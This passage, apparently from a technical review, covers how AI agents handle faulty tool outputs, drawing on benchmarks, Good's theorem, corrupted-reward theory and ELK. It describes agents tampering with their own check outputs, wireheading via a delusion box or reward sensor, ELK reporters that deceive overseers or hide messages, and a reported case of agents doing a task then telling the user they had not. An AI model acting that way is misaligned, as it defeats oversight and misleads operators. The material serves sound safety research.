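Finally, the researchers examined the activations of three of the models as they used the code executor. Probes of these activations distinguished correct outputs from wrong ones almost perfectly, even when the agent went on to accept both. They then tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes. The direction was the average difference between activations after wrong outputs and after correct ones.

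Weak steering reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy when outputs were wrong from 23% to 29%, without lowering its accuracy when they were correct. At four times that strength, adoption fell to 3%, but accuracy with correct outputs dropped from 100% to 10%. With Gemma 4 31B, weak steering slightly lowered adoption but cut accuracy with wrong outputs from 17% to 7%, while steering in the opposite direction raised it to as much as 36%. The direction evidently isn't a simple control for distrust that works the same way in every model.

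The steering results also show that adoption alone is a poor target, because an agent can avoid repeating a planted error by giving a different wrong answer or failing to finish. When the strongest steering reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption to 3%, the model answered 2% of the problems correctly and left 38% without a usable answer.

### One wrong output followed by honest ones

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports much more favourable results. The researchers took runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question by combining several facts, replaced one output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with working tools. They did this 3,175 times with three models and six kinds of change. Of the runs they judged, 87.5% still ended with the correct answer, and 54.8% did so without the agent acknowledging that the earlier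 evidence was wrong.

The two studies seem to disagree because they tested different situations. In Yang's experiments, the tool stayed faulty, so more searching produced more support for the same error. In the ICML study, the tool was wrong once and correct afterwards. Suppose each search is right 80% of the time and there are ten equally likely wrong answers. Each result then multiplies the odds of its answer, relative to any particular alternative, by 0.8/0.02 = 40. After one wrong result, one correct result makes the two answers equally likely, and a second makes the right answer 40 times as likely as the wrong one. So when the tool is wrong only once, an agent that keeps searching should recover even if it trusts the first result as much as the others.

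The ICML study's choice of questions also favoured recovery. It used only runs that had succeeded before the change, so the agent had already shown it could find the answer with these tools. In Yang's search experiment, the agents answered only 55% of the questions without a tool, and no query would return the correct answer. The studies also measure different outcomes. An agent that replies "I can't determine this" would count as having avoided the error, but not as having recovered.

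A correct final answer doesn't prove that the agent revised a belief. It might have known the answer from training or paid little attention to the altered output, and these cases are hard to tell apart when the agent says nothing about that output. The share of correct answers also depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases across conditions, compared with 71% to 78% for Llama 3.3 70B. Both models are now old. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence but usually missed wrong evidence that read fluently. This agrees with Yang's study, where agents adopted plausible errors more often.

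An agent that recovers from a wrong tool output without reporting it completes its immediate task but leaves the wrong output in the log. Another agent that later reads the log may rely on that output without doing the searches that corrected it. An operator who estimates the tool's reliability from reported faults will also rate it too highly.

Together, the two studies suggest that an agent's chance of recovering depends largely on whether it can reach a source that doesn't share the fault. *AgentNoiseBench*, another ICML benchmark, adds faulty tool outputs or unclear user requests while keeping tasks solvable. Current agents tested on it were still sensitive to these disturbances, so an agent may not take a correct path even when one exists.

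### Outputs that contradict each other

An agent can notice that two tools disagree without any knowledge of its own. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when they find such a conflict or another reason not to continue. An automated pipeline generated 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair could be completed as asked, and the other contained a single change that meant the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. In one example, the agent had to confirm that a policy document was the approved 2024 version before using it, but the file's own data gave the year as 2024 while the official registry gave 2025.

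An agent passed only if it completed the ordinary task and stopped on the changed one. An agent that always acted or always refused would therefore score zero, and one that chose at random would score at most 25%. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%.

Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories, with an average score of 28% and a best score of 40%. Agents scored about twice as high, at 56%, when a tool failure prevented them from completing the task. With conflicting evidence, their difficulty was mostly in stopping, as they completed the ordinary task 43 percentage points more often than they recognised the problem in its counterpart.

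These results are harder to defend as rational deference, because the conflict is between two outputs rather than between a tool and the agent's memory. An agent could still have a good reason to prefer one output. An official registry may well be more reliable than data in a file, and a user who wants a quick report might prefer an answer that uses the registry and mentions the discrepancy. The benchmark credits only an explicit refusal or a request for clarification, so it probably counts some sensible responses as failures. Each category also has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each task once.

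In the categories where agents could discover the problem only by using tools, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped them. Failing to read the evidence doesn't explain most of the errors. In some runs, the agent read out a warning and then carried on. In 2.6% of runs that should have ended in a refusal, the agent went ahead with the task and then told the user that it had not.

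## When to call a tool, check its output or do without it

How much an agent gains from a right output, or loses by trusting a wrong one, depends on what it does next. After one "down" output, the probability of an outage is 1/3. Suppose the agent can switch visitors to a backup server, for a loss of 10 whether or not the outage is real, or ignore the alarm, for a loss of 40 if the outage is real and 0 if it isn't. Ignoring the alarm has an expected loss of 40/3, or about 13.3, so the agent should switch. With these losses, it should switch whenever the probability of an outage is above 10/40, or 0.25.

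Before switching, the agent could call a second tool that has the same error rates and makes its errors independently:

| Second tool returns | Probability of this output | Probability of an outage | Better action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Down" | 0.383 | 0.83 | Switch | 10 |
| "Up" | 0.617 | 0.027 | Ignore | 1.1 |

The probability-weighted average of the two costs is 4.5. The second reading therefore lowers the expected cost from 10 to 4.5, so its value of information is 5.5. The agent should take the reading only if the money and time it requires are worth no more than that. An agent that knew the true state would have an expected cost of 3.3, so no reading can be worth more than 6.7.

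All of this value comes from the chance of an "up" result, which would change the agent's decision. A tool that reads the same cache as the first tool can only repeat "down", so it is worth nothing. A tool that copies the first tool's output half the time is worth 2.75.

Further readings soon lose their value. If the second tool also returns "down", a third independent reading is worth only about 0.3. If the third is also "down", a fourth is worth nothing on its own, because even an "up" would leave the probability of an outage at 0.71.

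The value of an early call can depend on later ones, so an agent that values every call as if it were the last will make too few calls. At the prior of 0.05, the agent would do nothing, at an expected loss of 2. The first call to the status tool is worth only 0.475 if the agent must act on the result straight away. If it can follow a "down" result with a free call to the second tool, the first call is worth about 1.26.

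### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that updates correctly, and raises it if some possible result would change the agent's decision. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof. Let *g*(*k*, *j*) be the part of the expected utility that comes from cases where the observation is *k* and the agent takes action *j*. Then:

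$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

The left side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right side is that of deciding now. For the backup server, the corresponding costs are:

| | Switch | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Second tool returns "down" | 3.83 | 12.67 |
| Second tool returns "up" | 6.17 | 0.67 |
| Total | 10 | 13.33 |

An agent that decides now has to choose one column, and the cheaper one costs 10. If it looks first, it can choose the cheaper entry in each row, which costs 3.83 + 0.67 = 4.5. Choosing row by row can't be worse, because the agent can still pick the same column every time.

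Before Good, Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the idea in an unpublished note in the 1920s. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The information must be free. Once a call costs money or time, the agent has to compare that cost with the call's value.
- Looking must not change the state or the actions available. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it.
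- The agent must be certain that it will update by Bayes' theorem and then choose the best action.
- The agent must have precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not carry over to agents whose probabilities are imprecise.
- The agent must not treat its own choice as evidence about the state.

Skyrms illustrates the last condition with a variation on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 only if a fairly reliable test predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that counts its choice as evidence takes only the opaque box. The agent would refuse a free look inside because it expects that it would then take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both would be evidence that the opaque box is empty.

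The theorem holds even if the agent learns nothing with certainty. Graves (1989) extends it to Jeffrey's rule in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. Skyrms shows that the agent need not follow Jeffrey's rule either, provided that it trusts its future beliefs. Trusting them means that if the agent learned only that it would later give an outage a probability of 0.7, it would have to adopt 0.7 now. The result therefore also covers an agent that reads no new output but thinks for longer about its log.

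### Trusting the wrong tool

Suppose the second tool's output is really a coin toss, but the agent believes the tool has the usual error rates. Half the time the tool returns "down", and the agent switches at a cost of 10. The other half it returns "up", and the agent ignores an alarm that still has a 1/3 chance of being real, at an expected cost of 13.3. The average cost is about 11.7, so the call adds 1.7 instead of saving the 5.5 the agent expected.

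The agent's mistaken trust causes the loss, because a coin toss does no harm to an agent that ignores it. A tool that always reported the opposite of the truth would be as useful as a perfect one to an agent that knew this, but an agent that took the tool's outputs at face value would have an expected cost of 20.

An agent might also know that it tends to trust tools too much. Suppose it will always treat the second tool as reliable, but recognises beforehand that the tool may be no better than a coin toss. It should refuse the free reading if it puts that chance above about 77%. An agent that could allow for this chance when updating would not need to refuse, since it could look at the output and switch anyway.

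Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that refusing information can be rational in such cases. How an agent will update is an empirical question, so a rational agent shouldn't be certain that it will update correctly, even if it always has. This applies well to language-model agents, because an operator can measure how often an agent adopts wrong outputs. If an agent can't discount a source that is often wrong, the operator may do better to remove the source.

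### Worse than no tool

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents with misleading tools do worse than agents that receive no evidence. All the agents had the same prompt and could search a small encyclopedia, look up a word on a page, or give an answer, with a limit of eight steps. The conditions differed only in whether the tool returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or none.

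The main tasks were HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from more than one page, and FEVER, where the agent judges whether evidence supports a claim. HotpotQA scores are F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. In the misleading condition for these two tasks, every search returned paragraphs from the wrong pages. A smaller test used arithmetic word problems and a calculator whose results were off by about 10%.

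| Task and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 39% |
| Calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

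The last column, which we can calculate from the other three, shows the share of tasks on which a tool can mislead before it is no better than having no evidence. This assumes the tool is entirely misleading on those tasks and correct on the rest. On HotpotQA, the share is only a fifth for GPT-4o but 93% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o does much better from memory, so it gains less from a good search tool and loses more to a bad one.

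The problem persisted with a better search engine. When Zhang and colleagues made sure that correct searches could return the right pages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.9 with correct evidence and 4.8 with misleading evidence. Misleading pages on the same topic as the question led to a score of 9.5. When the first search was misleading but later ones were correct, the score recovered to 39.1. This agrees with the ICML study in the previous section, where agents usually recovered from a single wrong output.

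The lowest scores are hard to explain only by agents believing the wrong pages. FEVER has at most three possible labels, so guessing should be right at least a third of the time, yet Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.1%. GPT-4o used 7.81 of its eight steps on average when its HotpotQA searches were misleading. Many of these agents probably kept searching until they ran out of steps and never answered, which would explain much of the loss.

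### What is left after rejecting bad evidence

Zhang and colleagues also tested a filter that drew two results for each query and accepted the evidence only if the results shared enough words. Otherwise, the agent received a message that the search had found nothing. When 70% of results were misleading, the filter accepted 106 of 1,279 results, and none of those 106 was misleading. Even so, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 by only 5.9 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.8.

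They explain this by how well the agent can do without the evidence. Qwen2.5-7B could answer 73 of the 300 questions from memory. The filter raised its success rate on those questions by 27.4 percentage points and slightly lowered it on the rest. Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of only 2.9 without evidence, so it could rarely answer correctly after rejecting a bad result.

The filter also seems to have rejected most of the correct results along with the misleading ones. If 30% of results are correct and the filter draws two independently, both will be correct 9% of the time, close to the 8% it accepted. Counting only wrongly accepted results makes such a filter look almost perfect, but an agent with a poor fallback also needs to know how much correct evidence the filter rejects.

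Telling the agent that its tools might be unreliable raised F1 by 1.4 to 5.7 points, depending on the model and the share of misleading results. Qwen2.5-7B failed more often when its first step contained more hedging, so expressing doubt was not enough to help.

### Deferring to a learned predictor

Deferring to a tool can also reduce accuracy when the tool works as designed, because another source may be better in some cases. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, studied this with a graph neural network, a model that classifies an item using its own features and those of the items linked to it. The agent had to sort papers in a citation network into 40 subject areas. It could ask the graph neural network for a paper's label, an anomaly score meant to show when the label was likely to be wrong, and the strength of the paper's links to others.

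An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B gave the network's answer between 97.6% and 99.2% of the time. In 83% of cases it made just one call, so it hardly ever asked for the score that might have warned it. This table gives the percentage of correct answers, grouped by how many of a paper's neighbours in the network share its subject:

| Neighbours with the same subject | Agent with the network | Network alone | Agent with neighbour lookup | Agent with no tool | Any of the three agents right |
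|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29 | 30 | 13 | 16 | 41 |
| 30% to 70% | 44 | 44 | 40 | 20 | 62 |
| 70% or more | 71 | 71 | 81 | 42 | 93 |

Wang and Vemuri measure the accuracy lost by deferring as the gap between the last column and the first, which is 12 to 22 percentage points. This exaggerates the agent's mistake, because the last column counts a case as right if any of the three agents got it right. Matching it would require knowing in advance which agent to believe. The agent with the network's tools also could not look up the neighbours' subjects, which only a separate agent could do. Its only alternative to the network was its own judgement, which was less accurate in every group.

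Other models did worse because they deferred less. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B followed the network in only 53% and 60% of cases and were right 32% and 36% of the time. The network was right 49% of the time on the same papers.

A program outside the agent could choose between the sources, and Wang and Vemuri tried several. One used the neighbour lookup whenever the neighbours' known subjects mostly agreed, and the network otherwise. This raised accuracy from 71% to 83% for papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject. But it lowered accuracy for the other groups, and overall accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%. A trained classifier with four signals, including the network's confidence and the number of neighbours, reached only 49.6%.

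The available information seems to limit performance. The best method they found for using those four signals reached 53.7%, compared with 65.6% for a perfect choice among the three agents. It recovered about a third of the gap, and a cruder method recovered about a sixth. To distrust a tool selectively, an agent needs information that differs between when the tool is right and when it is wrong. None of these methods used the anomaly score, so we don't know whether the agent lost anything by ignoring it.

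The agents' near-total agreement with the network may be specific to the models and prompt in the study. Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters agreed with it about equally often, but a version with 1.5 billion did so only 60% of the time. Wang and Vemuri tested no models larger than 7 billion parameters, and the models from other families deferred to the network much less. They also prompted the agents to consult tools before answering.

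### Whether a call is worth making

An agent that knew the value of each call in advance could skip the useless ones. *ToolGate* defines this value as the probability of a correct final answer if the call goes ahead, minus the probability if it doesn't. No single run can show both, so the researchers recorded which answer the agent favoured immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls to image tools. A call changed a wrong answer to a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer to a wrong one 9.9% of the time. The other 78.3% had no immediate effect on whether the answer was right, though some may have helped later.

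The researchers then trained a small classifier to decide whether each proposed call should go ahead. It reduced the calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02 and raised average accuracy from 70.8% to 72.5%. When its training data came from different benchmarks, accuracy was 71.2%, so the more dependable benefit is the reduction in calls. A version that used only the type of tool reached 72.1% accuracy, which suggests that many of the unnecessary calls came from particular tools rather than particular questions.

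Asking the agent to judge whether a call was worthwhile had the opposite effect. The agent made 5.88 calls per question, and its accuracy fell to 60.0%. Telling it to use tools sparingly made little difference.

In a separate experiment, a single contradictory output greatly changed an agent's estimates. The researchers showed the agent photographs that contained a certain object, along with a text message in place of a detector's output. When the message reported the object, the agent's average estimate of the probability that the object was visible was 0.993. When the message reported no such object, the average was 0.142, or 0.461 if the prompt told the agent to distrust outputs that contradicted what it saw.

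Such a large drop could be rational. The averages of 0.993 and 0.142 would fit an agent that is about 83% sure after looking at the photograph and believes the detector is right 97% of the time. With the sceptical prompt, the figures fit an agent that believes the detector is right about 92% of the time. These are rough calculations from averages, and *ToolGate* doesn't report how sure the agent was without any message. But they suggest that the agent assumed a low error rate that nobody had given it.

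### When to give up on a source

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) returned to the agents that search until they run out of steps. They again used HotpotQA questions and a limit of eight actions, but a failed search now returned an unrelated paragraph. The source either worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or began to fail at the third result. They asked the agent for a one-word verdict on each result, using a copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't affect the run.

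The agents recognised the problem but carried on. The models whose verdicts the researchers recorded called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. After five such verdicts in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 questions at that point, although it got 114 right when the program forced it to answer.

An agent that knew how these sources behaved could work out when to leave one. If the six kinds of source are equally common and the first result is useless because the source failed, the chance that it will never recover is 1 in 4. The chance rises to 1 in 3 after two failures and 1 in 2 after three, and after four the source must have failed for good.

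Continuing to search was not obviously wrong, because the standard prompt did not mention the action limit or that a missing answer counted as wrong. By Good's theorem, an agent with free searches and a known deadline loses nothing by searching until its last action, as long as it then answers. When the prompt stated both the limit and the scoring, the smaller models did roughly this, waiting until the last action to give 51% to 79% of their answers about a failing source.

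The researchers compared this with a rule that the agent must answer after five useless results in a row. They either wrote the rule in the prompt or had the program enforce it. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the six kinds of source:

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 19.2 | 26.3 | 44.8 | 50.9 |
| Limit stated | 32.8 | 31.2 | 46.4 | 58.1 |
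| Rule stated | 20.6 | 26.7 | 43.9 | 52.6 |
| Rule enforced | 23.7 | 32.8 | 47.4 | 57.2 |
| Limit stated and rule enforced | 37.5 | 33.7 | 47.8 | 57.8 |

Stating the limit worked about as well as enforcing the rule, and better for Qwen2.5-7B, so an operator who can tolerate extra searches may need only to state a clear limit. But when the limit doubled to 16 actions, the smaller models answered later and made about twice as many calls to a failing source, with no gain in accuracy. Telling them that each call carried a penalty of one-twentieth of the reward for a correct answer didn't make them stop sooner.

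Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5's stopping partly followed the evidence, and even it used up its actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have made it answer. Giving the smaller models information in other ways, such as a running count of useless results, also failed to make them stop for the right reason. Some of these models began to answer early whether or not the source was working.

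An agent can give up on a failing source more easily when it has another place to look. When the agents also had a slower, more expensive search tool that always worked, both Qwen3 models switched to it at the first useless result, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by the fourth action. The right number of failures to tolerate depends on how often sources recover. In this experiment, they recovered after at most three failures or not at all. With sources that take longer, a rule of giving up after five failures would sometimes make the agent stop just before the source recovers.

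### Choosing a check

An agent that doubts an output can repeat the call, read back the stored state, use an independent route, recompute the result, or test the tool on a case with a known answer. Each check can expose only some errors:

| Check | Can expose | Will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | Random errors and brief network faults | A stuck tool, or a cached wrong value |
| Read the state back | A success message for a change that didn't happen | A change still on its way, or one made as requested but to the wrong record |
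| Use an independent route | Any fault that the two routes don't share | A shared cause, such as a page that both sources copied |
| Recompute the result | A wrong calculation or an altered number | A wrong input or the wrong formula |
| Test on a known case | A stuck tool or a constant distortion | Faults that affect only some inputs |

The value of a check depends on which fault is likely. Take the status tool that has a 10% chance of being stuck on "down". After one "down", the probability of an outage is 0.21, so the agent would ignore the alarm at an expected cost of 8.4. These are the values of one further free reading, assuming the server's state doesn't change:

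| Check | Expected cost afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Test the tool on a server known to be working | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Call an independent tool that can't be stuck | 3.2 | 5.2 |

Repeating the call would be as good as calling another tool if the tool couldn't be stuck and its errors were independent. The agent can test the tool on a working server to learn whether to take the alarm seriously, but this provides no new information about the server it cares about.

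The two faults in *Don't Blindly Trust It* require different checks. In the search experiment with a filter, the filter exposed misleading results by comparing two of them, because each result could be misleading independently of the last. The faulty calculator stored its wrong values and returned the same one whenever the agent repeated a calculation, so a filter that compared two calls would have accepted every error.

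An agent can check a calculator by redoing the calculation itself, but this check is only as reliable as the agent's own arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B solved 52% of those problems without calculator results, so its own answer would often have been wrong too. Testing the calculator on a sum with an obvious answer would have exposed the fault more reliably, because the calculator shifted every whole-number result by at least 1.

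If an independent method contradicts the tool, an agent that knows the error rates of both can use them to decide which to trust. Otherwise, it may also need to check a case whose answer it already knows. That case should resemble the disputed one, because a classifier that is right about typical papers can still be wrong about a paper whose neighbours belong to other subjects.

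## Readings that the agent or an adversary can alter

The checks in the previous section suit tools that fail by accident. But someone, possibly the agent itself, may have made a tool give a wrong reading, and this is most likely when the truth is unwelcome.

Suppose the agent also looks after a backup of the server's data. A checking program prints "good" for 90% of intact backups and 10% of damaged ones, so "good" has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of an intact backup. Normally, the backup's condition determines the reading, apart from random errors. But the agent can also affect the reading, either by repairing the backup, which changes its condition and therefore the reading, or by editing the program to print "good", which changes only the reading. An intruder can edit the program too, and might do so to hide damage they have done to the backup.

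If there is a 0.3 chance that someone has made the program report "good" whatever the backup's condition, the probability of "good" is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93 for an intact backup and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 for a damaged one. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 2.5. An agent that gave the backup a 0.5 chance of being intact should raise it to 0.72 after seeing "good", instead of 0.90. A more accurate program would hardly help, because even with no errors of its own, its ratio would be only 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

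The arithmetic is the same as for a stuck tool, except that tampering often depends on the state. Suppose 5% of backups are damaged, and intruders force a "good" reading for 30% of those and no others, which is 1.5% of all readings. An agent that applied the 1.5% rate equally to intact and damaged backups would calculate a likelihood ratio of 7.9 for a "good" reading, but the correct ratio is 0.9/0.37, or about 2.4. The agent needs the tampering rate for damaged backups, which can be far higher than the average over all backups.

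Signs of tampering can also be misleading. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions for Camera Tamper Monitoring*, point out that covering or moving a surveillance camera silently invalidates every later analysis of its images. But switching on a light or walking close to the lens can change the image just as abruptly. Their detector checks for only two patterns, a covered lens that removes the image's texture and a sudden change in lighting, so the absence of an alert doesn't rule out other interference.

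An agent that edits the checking program to always report "good" need not be misled by the output. The observation function in a Bayes filter depends on the agent's action as well as the state, so the agent can account for the edit. "Good" now has probability 1 in both states, which gives the reading a likelihood ratio of 1. An operator who doesn't know about the edit will still give it a ratio of 9, and so will the agent later if its notes omit the edit.

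### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of agent would choose to control their own inputs. They imagined a delusion box, which sits between the agent and the world and runs any program the agent chooses on the incoming observations. If the world produces an observation *o*ᵉ, the agent receives *d*(*o*ᵉ), where *d* is that program. At first, the box passes observations through unchanged.

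They considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power:

| Agent | What it tries to maximise | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal in its observations | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
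| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds it can rule out | Not consistently, because its own program's output tells it little about the world |

Let *p* be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent gives to having such a box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects without using it, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth more than *p*. Not using it is worth less than *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). If it expects an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

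Ring and Orseau argue for these conclusions but don't prove them formally. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, because it doesn't deceive itself. But such an agent values information rather than intact backups, so it might damage a backup to see what happens.

The reinforcement-learning agent isn't necessarily deceived either. It can overwrite its reward and leave its other observations alone, so it may know that the backup is damaged. Better inference won't stop it from using the box, because it is trying to maximise the reading rather than improve the state. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can no longer observe the real world, because they have to replace their observations.

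Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent with this kind of goal gains nothing by forcing a "good" reading if its model still contains a damaged backup. The model may be wrong, but Hibbard argues that an inaccurate model causes much simpler failures than wireheading, in which an agent takes over its own reward signal. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is true, but the agent has to build its model from readings, so it still needs a way to find out which of them to trust.

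### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied how hard this is when the reading is a reward. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. In their model, each state *s* has a true reward, and a corruption function *C*ₛ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

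$$R_{\text{observed}}(s) = C_s\bigl(R_{\text{true}}(s)\bigr)$$

Regret measures an agent's performance by the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the true rewards from the start.

Their first result is that if any corruption is possible, no agent can have less than half the worst-case regret of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs every world with a mirror world where each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes to keep the observations the same. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 when it bakes cakes. These could be the true rewards, or the true rewards could be 0 and 0.4. Always baking loses 0.4 per step in the first world, and always showering loses 0.4 per step in the second. Choosing between them by coin toss loses an average of 0.2 per step in either world, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss.

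The second result is more surprising because it allows much less corruption. Everitt and colleagues assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach and stay in any state, and that high true rewards are common. They still constructed worlds with *n* potentially corrupt states in which an agent can lose 1 − 1/*n* per step in the long run, or 0.9 with ten such states. This applies both to an agent that maximises the observed reward and to one that uses it only as evidence about the true reward. The second agent settles on the state that looks best given its prior, and that state may be corrupt.

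This is a worst-case result. The second agent does as well as any agent could on average across possible worlds, weighted by its prior. But it learns about each state's reward only from within that state, so it can't use observations from other states to detect a false reading in the shower. It relies entirely on its prior to judge where corruption is likely.

Everitt and colleagues therefore looked at agents that can observe a state's reward from other states, which they call decoupled reinforcement learning. In their example, there are two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one state gives corrupt observations:

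| | Observed in state 1 | Observed in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state shows only its own reward | 0 for state 1 | 1 for state 2 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Each state shows both rewards | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the second row, any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. More generally, when at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. The second condition is the same majority a trusted combiner needs to outvote faulty sensors. The agent that treats rewards as evidence then has per-step regret that falls to zero over time.

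The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful, or have people evaluate its behaviour back in the lab. Watching what a supervisor does is less reliable if the robot sees the supervisor only in its current state, because that view may be corrupt too. The agent with the backup could have a second machine restore and inspect the data, as long as nobody who can edit the first program can also edit the second.

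This solution assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it is observing, so it fails if an intruder can alter every message about the backup, wherever the agent reads it. Everitt and colleagues also leave open what happens if the agent's actions can change the corruption function, as with a delusion box, or if the agent can't be sure which state it is in.

When cross-checking is impossible, an agent can use quantilisation, which means choosing at random among the options with high observed rewards instead of always taking the highest. Under favourable assumptions, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the long-run regret is at most about 0.06 per step. In a small grid with one corrupt square and four good ones, a standard learning agent and the best quantilising agent both observed an average reward of 0.92, but their true rewards were 0.01 and 0.77 respectively.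 With only one good square, the best quantilising agent's true reward was 0.38. Quantilisation doesn't show the agent which readings are false, so it works well only when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

### What a predictor leaves out

Sometimes a model contains the information that a reading is false, but nobody can extract it. The Alignment Research Center calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

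A plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera would look as good on video as one that stops the thief. Yet to predict the video correctly after such a plan, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues say that it "knows" (their quotation marks) the camera is false. The aim of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is to extract that information from the predictor.

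"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls it sensible to add independent sensors but advises against relying on them, because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools them all. The report also calls it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect a diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

Their first proposal is to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. The difficulty is that two very different reporters would pass this training:

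- The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into terms that people understand, and reports the theft.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, and reports that the diamond is safe.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when the video would fool a person, and those cases can't be in the training data because nobody could label them correctly. If someone labeled one incorrectly, the human simulator would fit the data better. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

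The following January and February, the Center offered prizes for solutions. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, although it had counterexamples to the main approaches:

| Proposal | How a dishonest reporter could still pass |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state, even when the video is the same | Use that state as a random number to choose among stories that fit the video |
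| Penalise a reporter that helps another model predict what people believe | Simulate people in a scrambled form that the other model can't use |
| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | Hide useful information in the wording, or in answers that people can't check |
| Require similar answers whenever the predictor's state is similar | Exploit cases where a small internal change, such as adding "not" to a sentence, means a large change in the world |
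| Limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter can read | Answer as a person would, when this requires less of the state than finding the truth |

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually would. The Alignment Research Center notes, for example, that some of the hidden messages may be too hard to compute in practice. It uses a strict standard because it wants methods that work even in the worst case. A developer who will accept a method that usually works has more options, but has to test them.

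### Testing for tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets for such tests in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. One turns the diamond example into short Python programs. A "protector" and a "robber" each change the contents or code of a vault. Three measurements then check the greatest shine among the vault's contents, the greatest hardness among them, and whether the vault's printed description includes a diamond. In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, so the hardness check still passes, and altered code gives false results for the other two measurements.

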